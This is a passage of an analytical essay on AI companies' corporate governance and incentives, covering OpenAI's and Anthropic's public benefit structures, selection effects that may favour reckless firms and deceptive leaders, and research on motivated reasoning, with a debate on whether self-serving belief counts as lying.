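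In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' profits. The change removed the caps on returns and left the non-profit with about a quarter of the shares and the power to appoint the board. The attorneys general of California and Delaware agreed to it, although Elon Musk was fighting it in court. A critic quoted in Fortune (2026) wouldn't be surprised if OpenAI asked to reopen that agreement if the structure lowered its share price. OpenAI has itself acknowledged that public investors would limit it. *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that when the company filed preliminary papers for a share sale in June 2026, it said it might wait because some of its plans were "likely easier as a private company". It didn't say which plans, so they could be risky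 or admirable.

Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, and it added a Long-Term Benefit Trust. The trust has five trustees and, unlike most trusts, serves a purpose rather than named beneficiaries. According to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), the trustees would at first choose one of the company's five directors and later a majority. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the prospectus that Mowshowitz analyses, describes the trustees as having no financial interest in the company and the power to elect most of the board. On most other matters, a company owned by the founders holds 50.1 percent of the votes. Anthropic's strategic business partners mainly hold non-voting shares, so they can't outvote the founders, though a supplier that controls chips still has influence.

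The trust can restrain Anthropic's leaders only as long as a large group of people with a financial stake in the company allows it. Fortune reported in June 2026 that a supermajority of investors could terminate the arrangement. On Mowshowitz's reading of the October prospectus, the founders and employees together can also overrule the trust. Many of those employees own shares.

Public benefit status allows directors to put safety first but doesn't require them to. In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), the law professor Stavros Gadinis uses the sale of Twitter to explain this freedom. Musk offered so much more than advisers thought the company was worth that the directors had a duty to shareholders to sell, whatever they thought of him as an owner. Directors of a public benefit corporation could have weighed other considerations. But a public benefit is hard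 to measure, and under Delaware law only shareholders can sue directors for balancing these considerations badly. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell's Tech Policy Institute, expects the real test to come when the public benefit becomes costly. Because of the status, the leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic can't use a legal duty to maximise profit as an excuse.

In June 2024 thirteen current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They wrote that AI companies have "strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight" and that specially designed corporate governance would not change this. They asked the companies to let staff criticise them over risks and to create an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and independent experts. They noted that ordinary whistleblower protections mostly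 cover illegal acts, and that few laws yet covered the dangers that worried them. The signatories knew the companies from the inside, but eleven of the thirteen came from OpenAI, and the letter describes no specific case in which a company put money ahead of safety.

### Whether only profit-maximisers stay at the frontier

In 2024 effective altruists debated a stronger claim, that only profit-maximisers can stay at the frontier. The argument is that only technology giants and very large investors can afford the computing power required. They won't invest billions in a company that might withhold a finished model for unselfish reasons when they could fund a rival that would sell it. Even founders who care only about safety must therefore behave like profit-maximisers or lose their place at the frontier. On this account, unusual corporate forms and safety promises last only until they start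 to cost money, even if nobody involved is greedy or dishonest.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties required safeguards to the capabilities of its models, seems to support this. The policy once committed the company to pause if its safeguards fell behind. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, a newsletter essay, points out that Anthropic removed this commitment on 24 February 2026, the same month it raised $30 billion. The company replaced it with goals it calls ambitious but nonbinding, along with regular risk reports and, in certain cases, outside review. The timing alone proves little, since a company that raises money so often makes many decisions close to a funding round.

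The essay's evidence that investors are indifferent is more telling. SaferAI, which grades developers' risk management, lowered Anthropic's score from 2.2 to 1.9 in October 2024 because the company had replaced measurable thresholds with vaguer ones. A year later it lowered the score to 1.7. SaferAI never restored the grade, and Anthropic's value later rose by more than $900 billion. Investors who ignore such changes allow a company's leaders to weaken its policy, but don't force them to.

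Other evidence counts against the claim. Anthropic refused to let the American government use its models for any lawful purpose, because that could include mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 President Trump said he had ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's technology, and the Department of War designated it a supply-chain risk. Courts have so far split over that designation. According to Nolan, Anthropic warns investors that, whoever wins, the dispute could lead customers to delay or drop purchases. A company that cared only about profit would probably have accepted the government's terms. Defenders of the claim can reply that the refusal may have won Anthropic admirers and recruits, but if they explain every sacrifice as a way to make money later, no evidence could prove them wrong.

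Investors also bought a record amount of stock in a company that was fighting its own government and had placed most of its board beyond their control. Evidently they will tolerate some departures from profit-seeking when they expect large returns. Samuel Marks, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, commented on Ngo's *What just happened?* (2026), a critical history of safety research at the leading developers. He wrote that Anthropic's leaders had generally responded to good arguments from safety staff, but conceded that the leaders might have tricked him into thinking so.

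All of this fits better with a weaker claim, that a frontier developer must look profitable enough to keep raising money and buying chips, but its leaders have choices above that minimum. The minimum rises as rivals spend more. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic told investors that it would not slow down alone and that it would lose to competitors unless it managed to "close the loop", which means having AI do the research that produces better AI. If that is true, staying in business now requires one of the steps that safety researchers fear most.

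### How an industry can change when nobody in it does

The argument so far depends on pressure changing what companies do. A selection effect can also make an industry more reckless without changing anyone's behaviour, if the more reckless people and firms are more likely to survive in their roles.

In a hypothetical market, ten developers start at equal size. Five test each new model for six weeks and five for one week, and none ever changes its policy. Customers and investors favour whoever releases first, so the hasty companies double their computing power every year, while the careful ones increase theirs by half.

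| Year | Careful companies' share of computing power | Average testing time, weighted by computing power |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 3.5 weeks |
| 2 | 36% | 2.8 weeks |
| 4 | 24% | 2.2 weeks |

After four years, the careful companies have grown fivefold, but average testing time has fallen by more than a third. If a company now needs at least 5 percent of the industry's computing power to train a frontier model, all five careful companies drop out because each has only 4.8 percent, and the average falls to one week. Someone comparing the two dates might conclude that companies had abandoned careful testing, although none had.

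The geneticist George Price published a formula in 1970 that separates selection from change within individuals. If *z* is a company's testing time, *w* is the factor by which it grows and *W* is the average growth factor, then

change in average *z* = Cov(*w*, *z*)/*W* + E(*w* × Δ*z*)/*W*.

The first term captures selection, because its covariance measures whether companies with longer tests grow faster or slower. The second term captures changes that companies make to their own policies. In the first year of the example, the second term is zero. The covariance is −0.625 and average growth is 1.75, so selection shortens the average test by 0.36 weeks.

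Individual AI companies also change over time. Anthropic weakened its Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI removed its profit caps. Selection among companies can't explain changes like these, but selection among the people inside them might. People who object to a company's direction may leave, and their replacements may never have held the old view.

Fundraising also affects who gets to lead AI developers. By preferring founders who sound committed, investors can favor deceptive candidates without meaning to. Suppose that 100 people want to run a frontier developer and that ten of them are willing to deceive. The honest ones tell investors that they would stop if the technology became too dangerous, and each has a 50 percent chance of surviving each funding round. The deceivers tell each audience what it wants to hear and have an 80 percent chance. After three rounds, about eleven honest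 candidates and five deceivers remain, so the share of deceivers has risen from 10 to 31 percent.

These numbers are invented, and different ones can reverse the result. If investors and staff often caught deceivers, so that only 40 percent survived each round, their share would fall to about 5 percent. Ambition and optimism can become common among developers without anyone evading detection, because people who think the technology is too dangerous to build seldom apply for the job. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg described a related problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse* (2016). When several well-meaning people can each take a risky step alone, whoever takes it is likely to be the person who most underestimates the harm.

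In a comment on Ngo's post, Jan Kulveit described a real case of restraint going unrewarded. In early 2023 his research group in Prague, which studies the alignment of complex systems, saw several easy ways to make language models more capable. Its members chose not to write about them, and got "~zero credit for steps not taken". The group struggled to keep staff and find funding, and he thinks it might have become rich and famous if it had pursued those ideas.

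Kulveit thinks the same filter affects who becomes known for integrity. Daniel Kokotajlo won wide respect for leaving OpenAI and warning the public, but if he had been more far-sighted and refused to join, he might never have attracted notice. Others in the discussion disagreed, and one said that working for a frontier developer damages a person's reputation in his circle. Kulveit later added that his group's funding had grown in 2026, which suggests that at least a small research group may be able to survive the disadvantages of restraint.

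Selection complicates the contrast between incentives and intent. An incentive-based explanation usually implies that most people would do the same in the leader's position. Under selection, most people might behave better, but they would lose the position or never get it. Similarly, whoever gets the only A under Garfinkel's grading curve is likely to be good at exams. An incentive-based explanation of the AI industry can therefore imply an intent-based explanation of its leaders, whose ambition or willingness to mislead helped them to the top. This doesn't prove that any particular chief executive is deceptive, but it does mean that pointing to the pressures on the industry is no defence of a leader's character, and that removing one leader may achieve little if a successor is selected in the same way.

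### Harm that no one chose

Companies can also do dangerous things because staff follow ordinary procedures. The classic study is *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) by the sociologist Diane Vaughan. The space shuttle Challenger broke apart in January 1986, killing its crew of seven, after a rubber seal in one of its booster rockets failed in cold weather. Vaughan came to reject the conclusion many people had drawn, that NASA managers knowingly risked lives to keep to their schedule, though she had begun with a similar suspicion.

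Engineers had first found in 1981 that hot gas was damaging the seals, which the design was supposed to prevent. They studied the damage, calculated that a margin of safety remained, recorded the risk as acceptable and approved the next flight. When the damage recurred, they compared it with what they had already accepted. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. The night before the launch, engineers at the booster manufacturer advised against flying below 53°F (12°C), the lowest temperature they had experience of. NASA's managers challenged their evidence, which was patchy by the agency's usual standards, and the manufacturer's managers withdrew the advice. The senior officials who gave the final approval never heard about the argument.

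Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers who had argued against the launch, disagreed with Vaughan's explanation and blamed the managers who overruled them. Vaughan also traced the routine to decisions by politicians and NASA's leaders, who had promised frequent flights on a tight budget. A routine can therefore pass on pressure from leaders to people who have never discussed it with them.

A former Google DeepMind employee describes a similar pattern in the comments on Ngo's history. The writer joined the communications and policy staff in 2018, when the team aimed for good publicity or none. It vetted public statements for anything that might cause controversy, and researchers who caused controversy could expect a stern email or a meeting. If an interviewer asked about existential risk, the team advised researchers to call such talk unhelpful alarmism rooted in science fiction, say that DeepMind's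 AI would be "safe by design", and then steer the conversation towards health or the climate.

According to the writer, the resistance to discussing AI safety came from the middle layers of the company, which ran communications policy. People there didn't know enough about the technology to realise that human-level AI might arrive soon and might not be safe by default. Changing the guidance took months of internal lobbying. This fits what Ngo, who also worked at DeepMind, says about the company's leaders, including co-founder Shane Legg, who had given talks on the danger before DeepMind existed.

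An outsider would have seen a worried researcher reciting this script as proof that the company was lying. According to the former employee, the script's writers mostly didn't believe in the danger, and the people who did had no part in writing it. A company can mislead the public this way without anyone in it planning to, although a researcher who repeated the lines while privately afraid would have come close to lying.

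The account is one person's memory of events several years old, and someone on the communications team couldn't have known everything the leadership wanted. Even if the founders never ordered the script, they could have told the team to drop it. The writer mentioned that distrust of other developers was the default at DeepMind but declined to say much more because the old communications training still ran "too deep". This reticence suggests that such habits last a long time.

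Routine is a weaker excuse once somebody has raised the alarm. *Why I left Google DeepMind* describes its author's effort to get the company to keep its commitment against supporting killer robots. He spent several months asking senior and respected people, inside and outside the company, to act, and nearly all declined. The essay gives only his side, and some of those people may have had good reasons or doubted that they could change anything. But he had told them what was at stake, so those who declined knew it when they decided not to act.

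## Self-serving belief, and whether it counts as bad intent

People who hear a warning and carry on as before seldom think they are ignoring it. They usually have reasons they believe. Motivated reasoning, or sincere belief shaped by convenience, is one way the pressures on a developer affect the judgment of the people who run it. It also makes incentives harder to separate from intent. The incentive explains why the belief arose, but the person then acts on the belief, defends it and asks others to rely on it.

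### How a reward becomes a belief

People's choices about what to read, whom to ask and when to stop checking can lead them to a useful belief, such as that a rival is reckless, even though they can't simply decide to believe it. *Four Types of Moral Wriggle Room* (Spiekermann, 2013) gives the example of a frequent flyer who thinks it wrong to cause needless emissions. The flyer avoids figures on how much flying emits, but likes to hear that planes are becoming more efficient and that other sources are worse. The flyer can also decide that a looser moral rule must apply because nobody else follows the strict one.

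Northgate's chief executive might have become convinced in a similar way that one week of tests was enough instead of six. He asks his engineers what the last five weeks have caught, rather than what they could catch. One report finds nothing serious, and he accepts it the same afternoon. Another describes a fault that turned up in week four, and he sends it back with good questions about the method. The launch date arrives before anyone has answered them. He then explains his decision to staff, investors and journalists, and it seems more obvious each time. The engineer who wrote the second report moves to another team. A year later, the chief executive remembers that the company studied the matter carefully and found that a week was enough. He has never said anything he thought was false, but he would have asked the same hard questions about the first report if he had disliked its conclusion.

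Spiekermann points out that people maintain a biased belief much more easily when everyone around them shares it. Such a belief is also easier to maintain when nobody can check it. Ngo argues in *What just happened?* that anyone can find a reason why a research project will help the world, because the future could go so many ways. One of his examples is the "overhang" argument. Some safety researchers defended speeding up one ingredient of AI progress right away, so that nobody could exploit it all at once later and cause a sudden, more dangerous jump. Any one of these arguments may be right, but Ngo found people using them to defend better algorithms, more investment and more public attention, which left very little to limit the pace later on.

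### Why a safety-minded company might need bad rivals

Shaya Zarkesh joined Anthropic in October 2024, came to lead a team that built tools for its researchers, and resigned about three months before publishing the open letter *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (2026). Zarkesh accepts that Anthropic's founders sincerely thought the world would be better off if people who understood the dangers of AI were among those building it. But if Anthropic is more likely than its competitors to do good, then keeping it ahead is a good deed in itself, and it becomes easier to justify giving up a safety rule that would slow the company down.

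Much of this justification depends on distrust of whoever would otherwise lead. Zarkesh worries that Anthropic therefore has an incentive to keep thinking badly of its competitors, especially Sam Altman and OpenAI, because its safety argument for racing them weakens as its view of them improves. Individual employees have the same incentive. Those who think of themselves as altruists find it very uncomfortable to consider that their work may do harm, and thinking better of other companies makes that possibility harder to dismiss. Zarkesh admits to having reasoned this way too, and to not seeing how much until after leaving.

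The race model from *Racing to the Precipice* illustrates how misplaced distrust could raise the risk of disaster. An unselfish Northgate with a lead of 0.2 accepted a 50 percent chance of disaster because it believed its rival's safety level was 0.3. But if the rival's true level was 0.6, Northgate could have won with a level just under 0.8 and about a 20 percent chance of disaster. Its mistake made it more dangerous than the rival, whose safety level carried a 40 percent chance of disaster. And if the rival sees Northgate cutting corners and does the same, the rival's safety level will fall toward the one Northgate assumed.

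As evidence for this pattern at Anthropic, Zarkesh describes changes in the company's strategy. Its leaders were at first unsure whether to do research on making AI more capable. They then aimed to stay near the frontier without speeding it up, and later came to think it desirable to push towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. Motivated reasoning would produce such a sequence, but so would honest people responding to rapid AI progress and rivals' continued spending. The letter also credits Anthropic with sacrifices that no competitor forced on it, such as delaying its next large training run and moving many researchers from capabilities to safety, so its leaders' beliefs evidently still allow some restraint.

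The distrust may also be accurate, since having a motive to believe something doesn't make it false. OpenAI's directors accused Altman of lacking candour in 2023. Zarkesh's more generous view of the competition formed during hundreds of conversations with people at other companies, in AI safety and in the media, who have their own leanings. Someone who has resigned also has a motive to believe that resigning was right.

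A better test of motivated distrust is whether anything a rival does could reduce it. Zarkesh offers a possible case. In November 2026 OpenAI published figures on how well its base models predict text, as a possible yardstick for an agreement to slow down. Developers normally guard such figures closely. Zarkesh considers publishing them an act of good faith, but allows that OpenAI may favour the yardstick because it suits the company. There are reasonable objections to almost any yardstick, and Zarkesh thinks even Anthropic may struggle to separate its technical objections from its competitive ones.

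Attachment to one's work can distort beliefs, as money can. Yoshua Bengio helped invent deep learning, the technique behind today's AI. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, Bengio (2026) admits that for years he played down colleagues' warnings because he couldn't face the thought that his life's work might do harm. He told himself that any catastrophic risk was remote and that others would find solutions in time. He calls this motivated reasoning, "believing what I needed to believe" to go on doing work he loved. The release of ChatGPT in 2022 made this too hard to keep up, and he turned to research on reducing the risks.

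Bengio's recollection is good evidence that love of the work can be a strong enough motive, but weaker evidence of what caused his old belief. Many researchers with less at stake also thought in 2015 that human-level AI was far off, and people who change their minds often judge their earlier selves harshly. ChatGPT was also new evidence, which an unbiased person would have taken into account.

Bengio also quotes Coxon, the researcher who resigned from Anthropic, describing an "atmosphere of almost resignation" among colleagues who accepted that the race was happening anyway. That belief is gloomy but also convenient, because if nobody can change the outcome, a person's own job can't be making it worse.

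Researchers disagree about how common self-serving belief is. Ngo thinks that nearby rewards and power are the main influence on nearly everyone who works on making AI more capable, and that they influence these people too strongly for them to seriously consider unconventional strategies. He credits alignment researchers with thinking about their effect on the world more earnestly than any other group of similar size. Yet most of his history is about how alignment researchers went wrong, and he includes himself. When he reread an old forum post that criticised the community's attitude to AI companies, he found that he had voted against it, probably because he feared that the community would alienate OpenAI. Earnest people may be more prone to motivated reasoning in one respect, because someone who needs a moral reason for every project has more cause to invent one.

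### What people do when they can avoid knowing

*Exploiting Moral Wiggle Room* (Dana, Weber and Kuang, 2007) describes an experiment that gave people an easy way to avoid knowing whether they were harming someone. Participants divided money with an anonymous stranger. In the basic version, they could take $6 and leave the stranger $1, or take $5 and leave the stranger $5. According to Spiekermann's review of the results, 74 percent chose the equal split, giving up $1 so that the stranger would get $4 more.

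A second group didn't know which of two versions of the game they were playing. Each version was equally likely, and the decider's own payoffs were the same in both.

| Choice | Decider gets | Stranger gets in version 1 | Stranger gets in version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $6 | $1 | $5 |
| B | $5 | $5 | $1 |

Deciders could click a button to find out the version for free. Forty-four percent didn't click, and 86 percent of those chose A. Of those who clicked and found they were in version 1, only 25 percent chose A.

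A is a decent choice for someone who hasn't looked, because both options give the stranger $3 on average and A pays the decider a dollar more. The selfish act was declining to click. A decider who looked and always chose the better option for the stranger would earn $5.50 on average, and the stranger would always get $5. A decider who stays ignorant and takes A earns 50 cents more, while the stranger gets $2 less on average, and the decider can truthfully say he didn't know.

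The original groups were small (74 percent was 14 of 19 people), but the result has held up. *Exploiting moral wiggle room* (Larson and Capra, 2009) confirmed it in a double-blind experiment, which makes it less likely that participants were only trying to impress the researchers. *Ignorance by choice* (Vu, Soraperra and colleagues) combined 56 comparisons involving 6,531 people. It found that 40 percent avoided easily available information about how their choices affected others, and that the chance to avoid it reduced altruistic choices by 15.6 percentage points.

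It is less clear what people who don't click are thinking. Dana and colleagues concluded that many people's preference for fairness is an illusion, because they behave fairly only when they have no excuse not to. Spiekermann and a co-author have suggested that some participants sincerely hold a looser principle, that fairness requires a sacrifice only when they are certain someone else would otherwise lose. If so, they aren't deceiving themselves. An executive could similarly believe that a possible harm to the public counts for much less than a certain loss to the company. That principle would be convenient for the executive, but people with nothing to gain from it may hold it too.

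In another version of the experiment, described in Marginal Revolution's *Moral Wiggle Room* (2006), two people decided together, and the stranger got the bad outcome only if both chose selfishly. Each person could blame the other, and each was much more likely to choose selfishly. This version is closer to how companies work, since big decisions at a frontier developer typically need the agreement of several executives, and often of a board.

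### How taking a side changes a judgement

Linda Babcock and George Loewenstein studied what people come to believe once they have a side. *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (1997) reviews experiments they ran with colleagues using a real Texas lawsuit, in which an injured motorcyclist sued a driver for $100,000. They randomly assigned participants to play the motorcyclist or the driver and gave both the same documents. Each participant guessed how much a judge had awarded, with a small bonus for a close guess, and said what settlement would be fair. Each pair then tried to agree on a payment, and delay cost both of them money.

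Some participants learned their role before they read the documents. Those playing the motorcyclist guessed about $18,600 higher on average than those playing the driver, and 28 percent of the pairs failed to settle. When other participants learned their role after reading the same documents, the gap was about $6,900, and 6 percent of the pairs failed to settle. Everyone had a side and the same facts by the time they bargained, so having a side while reading must have affected which facts seemed important, as it did for Northgate's chief executive when he compared the two reports.

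The researchers also looked for a remedy. Telling participants about the bias didn't help, because they expected it to affect their opponent. Asking them to list the weaknesses in their own case worked much better. It reduced the gap between the two sides' guesses from about $21,800 to about $4,700, and the share of pairs that failed to settle from 35 to 4 percent. This gives some support to the idea that people can learn to resist motivated reasoning, but it also suggests that knowing a lot about it, as many AI safety researchers do, doesn't protect them from it.

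An experiment by the economist James Konow, which Spiekermann describes, makes it less plausible that people in these experiments were bargaining for effect and privately knew better. Participants each stuffed ten envelopes. Konow credited some of them with 55 to 75 cents per envelope and their partners with only 25 to 45 cents, and told everyone that the difference was arbitrary. When the better-credited participants divided the joint earnings, they kept 59 percent on average. Konow then asked them to divide money between two strangers with the same unequal credits. Although they had nothing to gain, on average they still gave more to the better-credited stranger. People who hadn't first divided money of their own split the strangers' earnings equally. Some participants seem to have persuaded themselves that their excuse for keeping more was a fair principle, although Spiekermann allows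 that they may only have sympathised with the stranger who resembled them.

### From students to executives

Training and experience don't seem to remove the bias. Stark and Milyavsky, who studied 468 students at twelve American law schools, cite earlier research in which practising lawyers also made self-serving judgements of fairness when they took a client's side. The Babcock and Loewenstein review includes a field study of pay talks in Pennsylvania, where the negotiators were experienced and had real money at stake. Teachers' unions and school boards each preferred to compare their district with neighbours whose salaries suited their argument.

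Unlike participants in an experiment, executives are not assigned a side at random. People who already distrusted OpenAI were more likely to found or join Anthropic. So if staff at different developers hold beliefs that favour their own employer, some of the difference in their beliefs existed before they were hired.

An executive who overestimates demand for a product will soon find out from the sales figures. The belief that a catastrophe is unlikely isn't corrected this way, because every release that doesn't end in disaster seems to confirm it, whether the chance of disaster was one in a million or one in twenty. Motivated reasoning about AI is therefore likely to last longest in beliefs about catastrophic risk, which matter most to people outside the companies.

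Frontier developers also differ somewhat from the people who refused to click, because they pay staff to look for dangers in their models and publish much of what those staff find. Their bias may have more to do with how they judge what the public would accept. In an experiment by Cristina Bicchieri and Alex Chavez, also in Spiekermann's review, one person could propose to divide $10 equally, keep $8, or toss a coin to choose between these two splits. Eighty-one percent of proposers thought the coin toss was fair, compared with 51 percent of receivers. The proposers guessed that 76 percent of receivers would agree with them. Developers are in the proposers' position when they decide how large a risk people outside the company would tolerate for AI's benefits.

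These experiments make it reasonable to expect some self-serving belief at every frontier developer, including those with the best reputations. But we can't tell from them whether a particular chief executive's view of a rival is biased, let alone wrong. In the first experiment, 26 percent of deciders were selfish without any excuse, and more than half of those who had an excuse didn't use it.

### Whether to call it lying

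In *The AI Timelines Scam* (2019), Jessica Taylor, a former AI safety researcher, argued that people in the field had strong incentives to predict that human-level AI would arrive soon. Optimistic projects attract more money, and her example was the Human Brain Project, whose founder predicted in 2009 that it would simulate a human brain within ten years. The project received €1.3 billion from the European Union, and many people considered it a failure by 2013. She also argued that fear of others building dangerous AI first justified claims on resources, and that researchers treated critics of the field badly. Taylor thought most of the people involved were hiding the deception from themselves, and she didn't accuse them of consciously lying, but she still described the public as duped into believing a lie.

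Scott Alexander, who had popularised the terms mistake theory and conflict theory, replied with *Against Lie Inflation* (2019). He wanted to keep "lie" for statements that the speaker knows to be false. He argued that everyone is biased about something, so a word that covers bias would apply to everybody and no longer pick out people who deceive on purpose. He expected people would then call their opponents liars but excuse the same conduct on their own side as ordinary human failing. He also thought that people told they may be biased might listen, while people called liars would get angry and stop listening.

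The programmer Zack M. Davis agreed that "lie" was often the wrong word but rejected some of Alexander's reasons. He argued that whether someone's statements are deceptive doesn't depend on how angry the person would be to hear it. He added that people can abuse a narrow definition to protect the guilty, by passing off lies as mere bias, just as they can abuse a broad one to attack the innocent. Davis quoted an account of a company whose staff falsely assured customers that a feature existed and that others were already using it. The person who gave the account believed that the staff also lied to themselves about whether they were lying. Alexander answered that choosing a definition is more like designing a programming language than reporting a fact, and that if a rule will cause users to make constant mistakes, that is a good reason to choose another.

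A reader who joined the discussion proposed a scale based on someone who says "ten minutes" when the true answer is twenty. To adapt it to Northgate, suppose the chief executive announces that one week of tests catches everything important, which is false. A friend then asks him about it privately, with nothing at stake.

| What the chief executive would tell the friend | What the announcement was |
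|---|---|
| That he had planned in advance how to mislead people | A deliberate lie |
| That a week isn't really enough, although he hadn't thought of the announcement as a lie | Also a lie, in most people's view |
| That a week is enough, until he went through the evidence again and noticed how he had bent it | Motivated reasoning |
| That a week is enough, after weighing the evidence fairly | An honest mistake |

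When deciding what to call a lie, Alexander would group motivated reasoning with honest mistakes, and he understood Taylor to want it grouped with lies. Both agree that it is bad, but they disagree about which grouping better helps people understand one another.

In *Algorithmic Intent* (2020), Davis suggests a separate term, algorithmic intent, for behaviour that is organised to reach a goal whether or not the person is aware of it. He distinguishes random errors from useful ones. Someone who adds 143 and 28, forgets to carry the one and gets 161 gains nothing from the mistake and says "oops" when corrected. By contrast, a father who has promised to talk calmly to his teenage son "loses control" and makes threats, and he tends to do so when calm talk isn't getting him what he wants. He needn't have planned the outbursts, but anyone trying to predict them would do well to assume that they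 serve a purpose.

One critic objected that by this standard, people with pale skin intend to absorb more vitamin D. A defender of the idea answered that it applies only when assuming a goal makes someone's behaviour much easier to predict, and nobody needs to assume a goal to predict skin colour.

The idea is useful for judging AI developers mainly because it suggests a test. If Northgate's chief executive makes honest mistakes about safety, they should sometimes delay a launch and sometimes speed one up. If nearly all of them speed up launches, and he finds a new reason for the same conclusion whenever someone refutes the old one, his errors are serving a purpose. Observers can check this without knowing his private thoughts, but they need a long record of his decisions. The record has to be his own because selection could produce a one-sided pattern across an industry even if everyone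 in it were honest.

Taylor's essay illustrates why a motive for holding a belief is a reason to recheck the evidence but can't show whether the belief is true. She considered it unlikely that human-level AI would arrive within twenty years. In the seven years since, AI has advanced much faster than that judgement suggested, and Ngo writes that researchers are now much closer to human-level AI without having discovered anything fundamentally new about intelligence. The pressures Taylor described were real, but the prediction they favoured has held up better than her doubts.

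The two sides also disagree about how much to blame people for deceptions they aren't aware of. Taylor warned that if only conscious deception is punished, power will go to people who can conveniently forget things and avoid examining themselves. She compared them to a seller who has enough information to know that a medicine doesn't work but says he wasn't aware of it. Wei Dai, a computer engineer, gave several reasons for treating conscious deception more severely. He argued that a conscious deceiver can put more thought into the deception and so do more damage. He also argued that because unconscious deception is hard to distinguish from honest error, punishing it will harm many people who are innocent, or who feel innocent, and make enemies of them.

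Under American law, a court can deal with Taylor's seller without settling what he was conscious of. The False Claims Act, which covers fraud against the government, counts "deliberate ignorance" and "reckless disregard" of the truth as knowledge. Deliberate ignorance would cover a chief executive who avoided the test reports, but might not cover one who sincerely misjudged them.

Someone whose motivated reasoning is sincere isn't knowingly deceiving anyone, so the reasoning can count as bad intent only if they are aiming at personal gain against their stated purpose. That depends on whether people can aim at something without being aware of it, and Davis makes a good case that they can. But an accusation of bad intent usually implies that the person was aware of the aim, so anyone who bases one on a pattern of convenient errors will seem to claim more than the pattern proves. It is more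 accurate to say that the person keeps making errors that favour their own interests, even after being corrected, which is a serious criticism that others can check.

### Whether incentives excuse

People who admit that their conduct is questionable often blame the incentives. The psychologist Tal Yarkoni attacked this habit among scientists, many of whom used dubious statistics and said they needed publications to get jobs. In *No, it’s not The Incentives—it’s you*, Yarkoni (2018) accepts that the incentives in science are bad but rejects the idea that naming them is enough to justify giving in to them.

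Yarkoni first argues that blaming incentives could excuse any misconduct. The Dutch psychologist Diederik Stapel, who invented data for more than fifty publications, said that he "did not withstand the pressure to score, to publish". Hardly any scientists accepted this, because they had all faced the same pressure without fabricating data. By the same reasoning, the pressure can't have forced them into their own lesser misconduct. Yarkoni adds that people who blame incentives rarely have evidence of how much honesty would hurt their careers. He guesses that cutting corners might raise a graduate student's chance of a permanent post from 7 to 11 percent, which is very different from a choice between integrity and a career. Cutting corners also hurts competitors who follow the rules. At least half a dozen young researchers have told him that they would behave better once their jobs were secure,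 but he knows of none who did so in a meaningful way.

AI developers seldom give figures to support the claim "We would lose our place at the frontier," and investors have tolerated more departures from profit-seeking than it suggests. A developer that plans to use its influence for safety once it is far enough ahead resembles the researcher waiting for a permanent post. Anthropic's changing strategy, as Zarkesh describes it, partly fits this comparison, although the company's recent sacrifices count against it.

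Yarkoni's essay provoked a long argument on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers, under the heading *Tal Yarkoni*. Rohin Shah, a safety researcher who has worked at Google DeepMind, wrote the most detailed criticism. He complained that Yarkoni demanded data from others while offering none. He also thought people should be expected to follow incentives when competition for a few jobs is fierce, and guessed that for researchers who do become professors, following them might have raised their chances from 20 to 80 percent. Shah's main objection was that there are too many bad incentives for anyone to resist them all, so people should go along with most of them and choose a few areas in which to push back. But he agreed entirely with Yarkoni about those who promise to reform later.

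Another participant in the same discussion accepted Shah's general point and wouldn't judge people in most jobs harshly for following the incentives. This person made exceptions for institutions whose job is to find the truth and for those directly responsible for handling highly dangerous technologies. Frontier developers fall within the second exception, and arguably within the first as well, because they publish research on the risks of their own products.

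Other readers doubted that moral appeals achieve much. One person who replied to Yarkoni pointed out that bad incentives can harm science without corrupting good scientists, because they also favour people who are more willing to compromise. Another wrote that many people won't behave better until their circumstances change, and that expecting otherwise is like shaking a fist at the rain. Both points are about improving science as a whole, and are compatible with holding each scientist responsible. Yarkoni asks people to accept only some of the responsibility. He compares them to a speeding driver who may have had good reasons to hurry but doesn't blame the incentives when talking to the police officer.

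In Experimental History's *Incentives are for losers*, Adam Mastroianni similarly complains that talk of incentives makes obeying them seem normal or even noble. Conduct can be wrong even if most people in the same position would do it. Incentives can excuse it only if resisting them would have required a greater sacrifice than anyone could reasonably ask. The *Model Penal Code* excuses crimes committed under duress only if someone used or threatened unlawful force that a person of reasonable firmness couldn't have resisted, and it generally withholds the excuse from people who recklessly put themselves in that position. Losing customers to a rival is nothing like a threat of violence, and the founders of AI companies entered the race by choice. A junior engineer with a family to support and no say over launch dates has a better excuse, although even the engineer could probably find well-paid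 work elsewhere.

Blame is also an incentive. Davis notes that motivated reasoning, unlike a simple mistake, responds to rewards and penalties, so someone who expects to answer for a convenient belief has a reason to examine it sooner. But Wei Dai worries that people who sincerely feel innocent may defend themselves harder when blamed. The remedy that worked in the bargaining experiments avoids that problem because it involves no accusation. Northgate's board could apply it by requiring the chief executive to write down the best case for keeping all six weeks of tests before he can cut them.

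## What private records show about deliberate deception

If Northgate's chief executive had to write down the best case for six weeks of tests before cutting them, the document would also show outsiders what he knew. They seldom have such evidence, and his conduct alone could hardly reveal what he believed, because greed, panic, honest error and motivated reasoning could all lead a company to shorten its tests and then announce "full testing". But if a lawyer found a note from the same week in which he had written that one week wasn't enough, it would show that what he said differed from what he believed.

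Proving deliberate deception requires both a private note and a statement that the writer made on the same point, at about the same time, to someone who was supposed to believe it. People writing for themselves have less reason to impress anyone, but they can still fool themselves. Noble reasons in a diary are therefore weak evidence of motive, weaker than an entry that embarrasses its writer.

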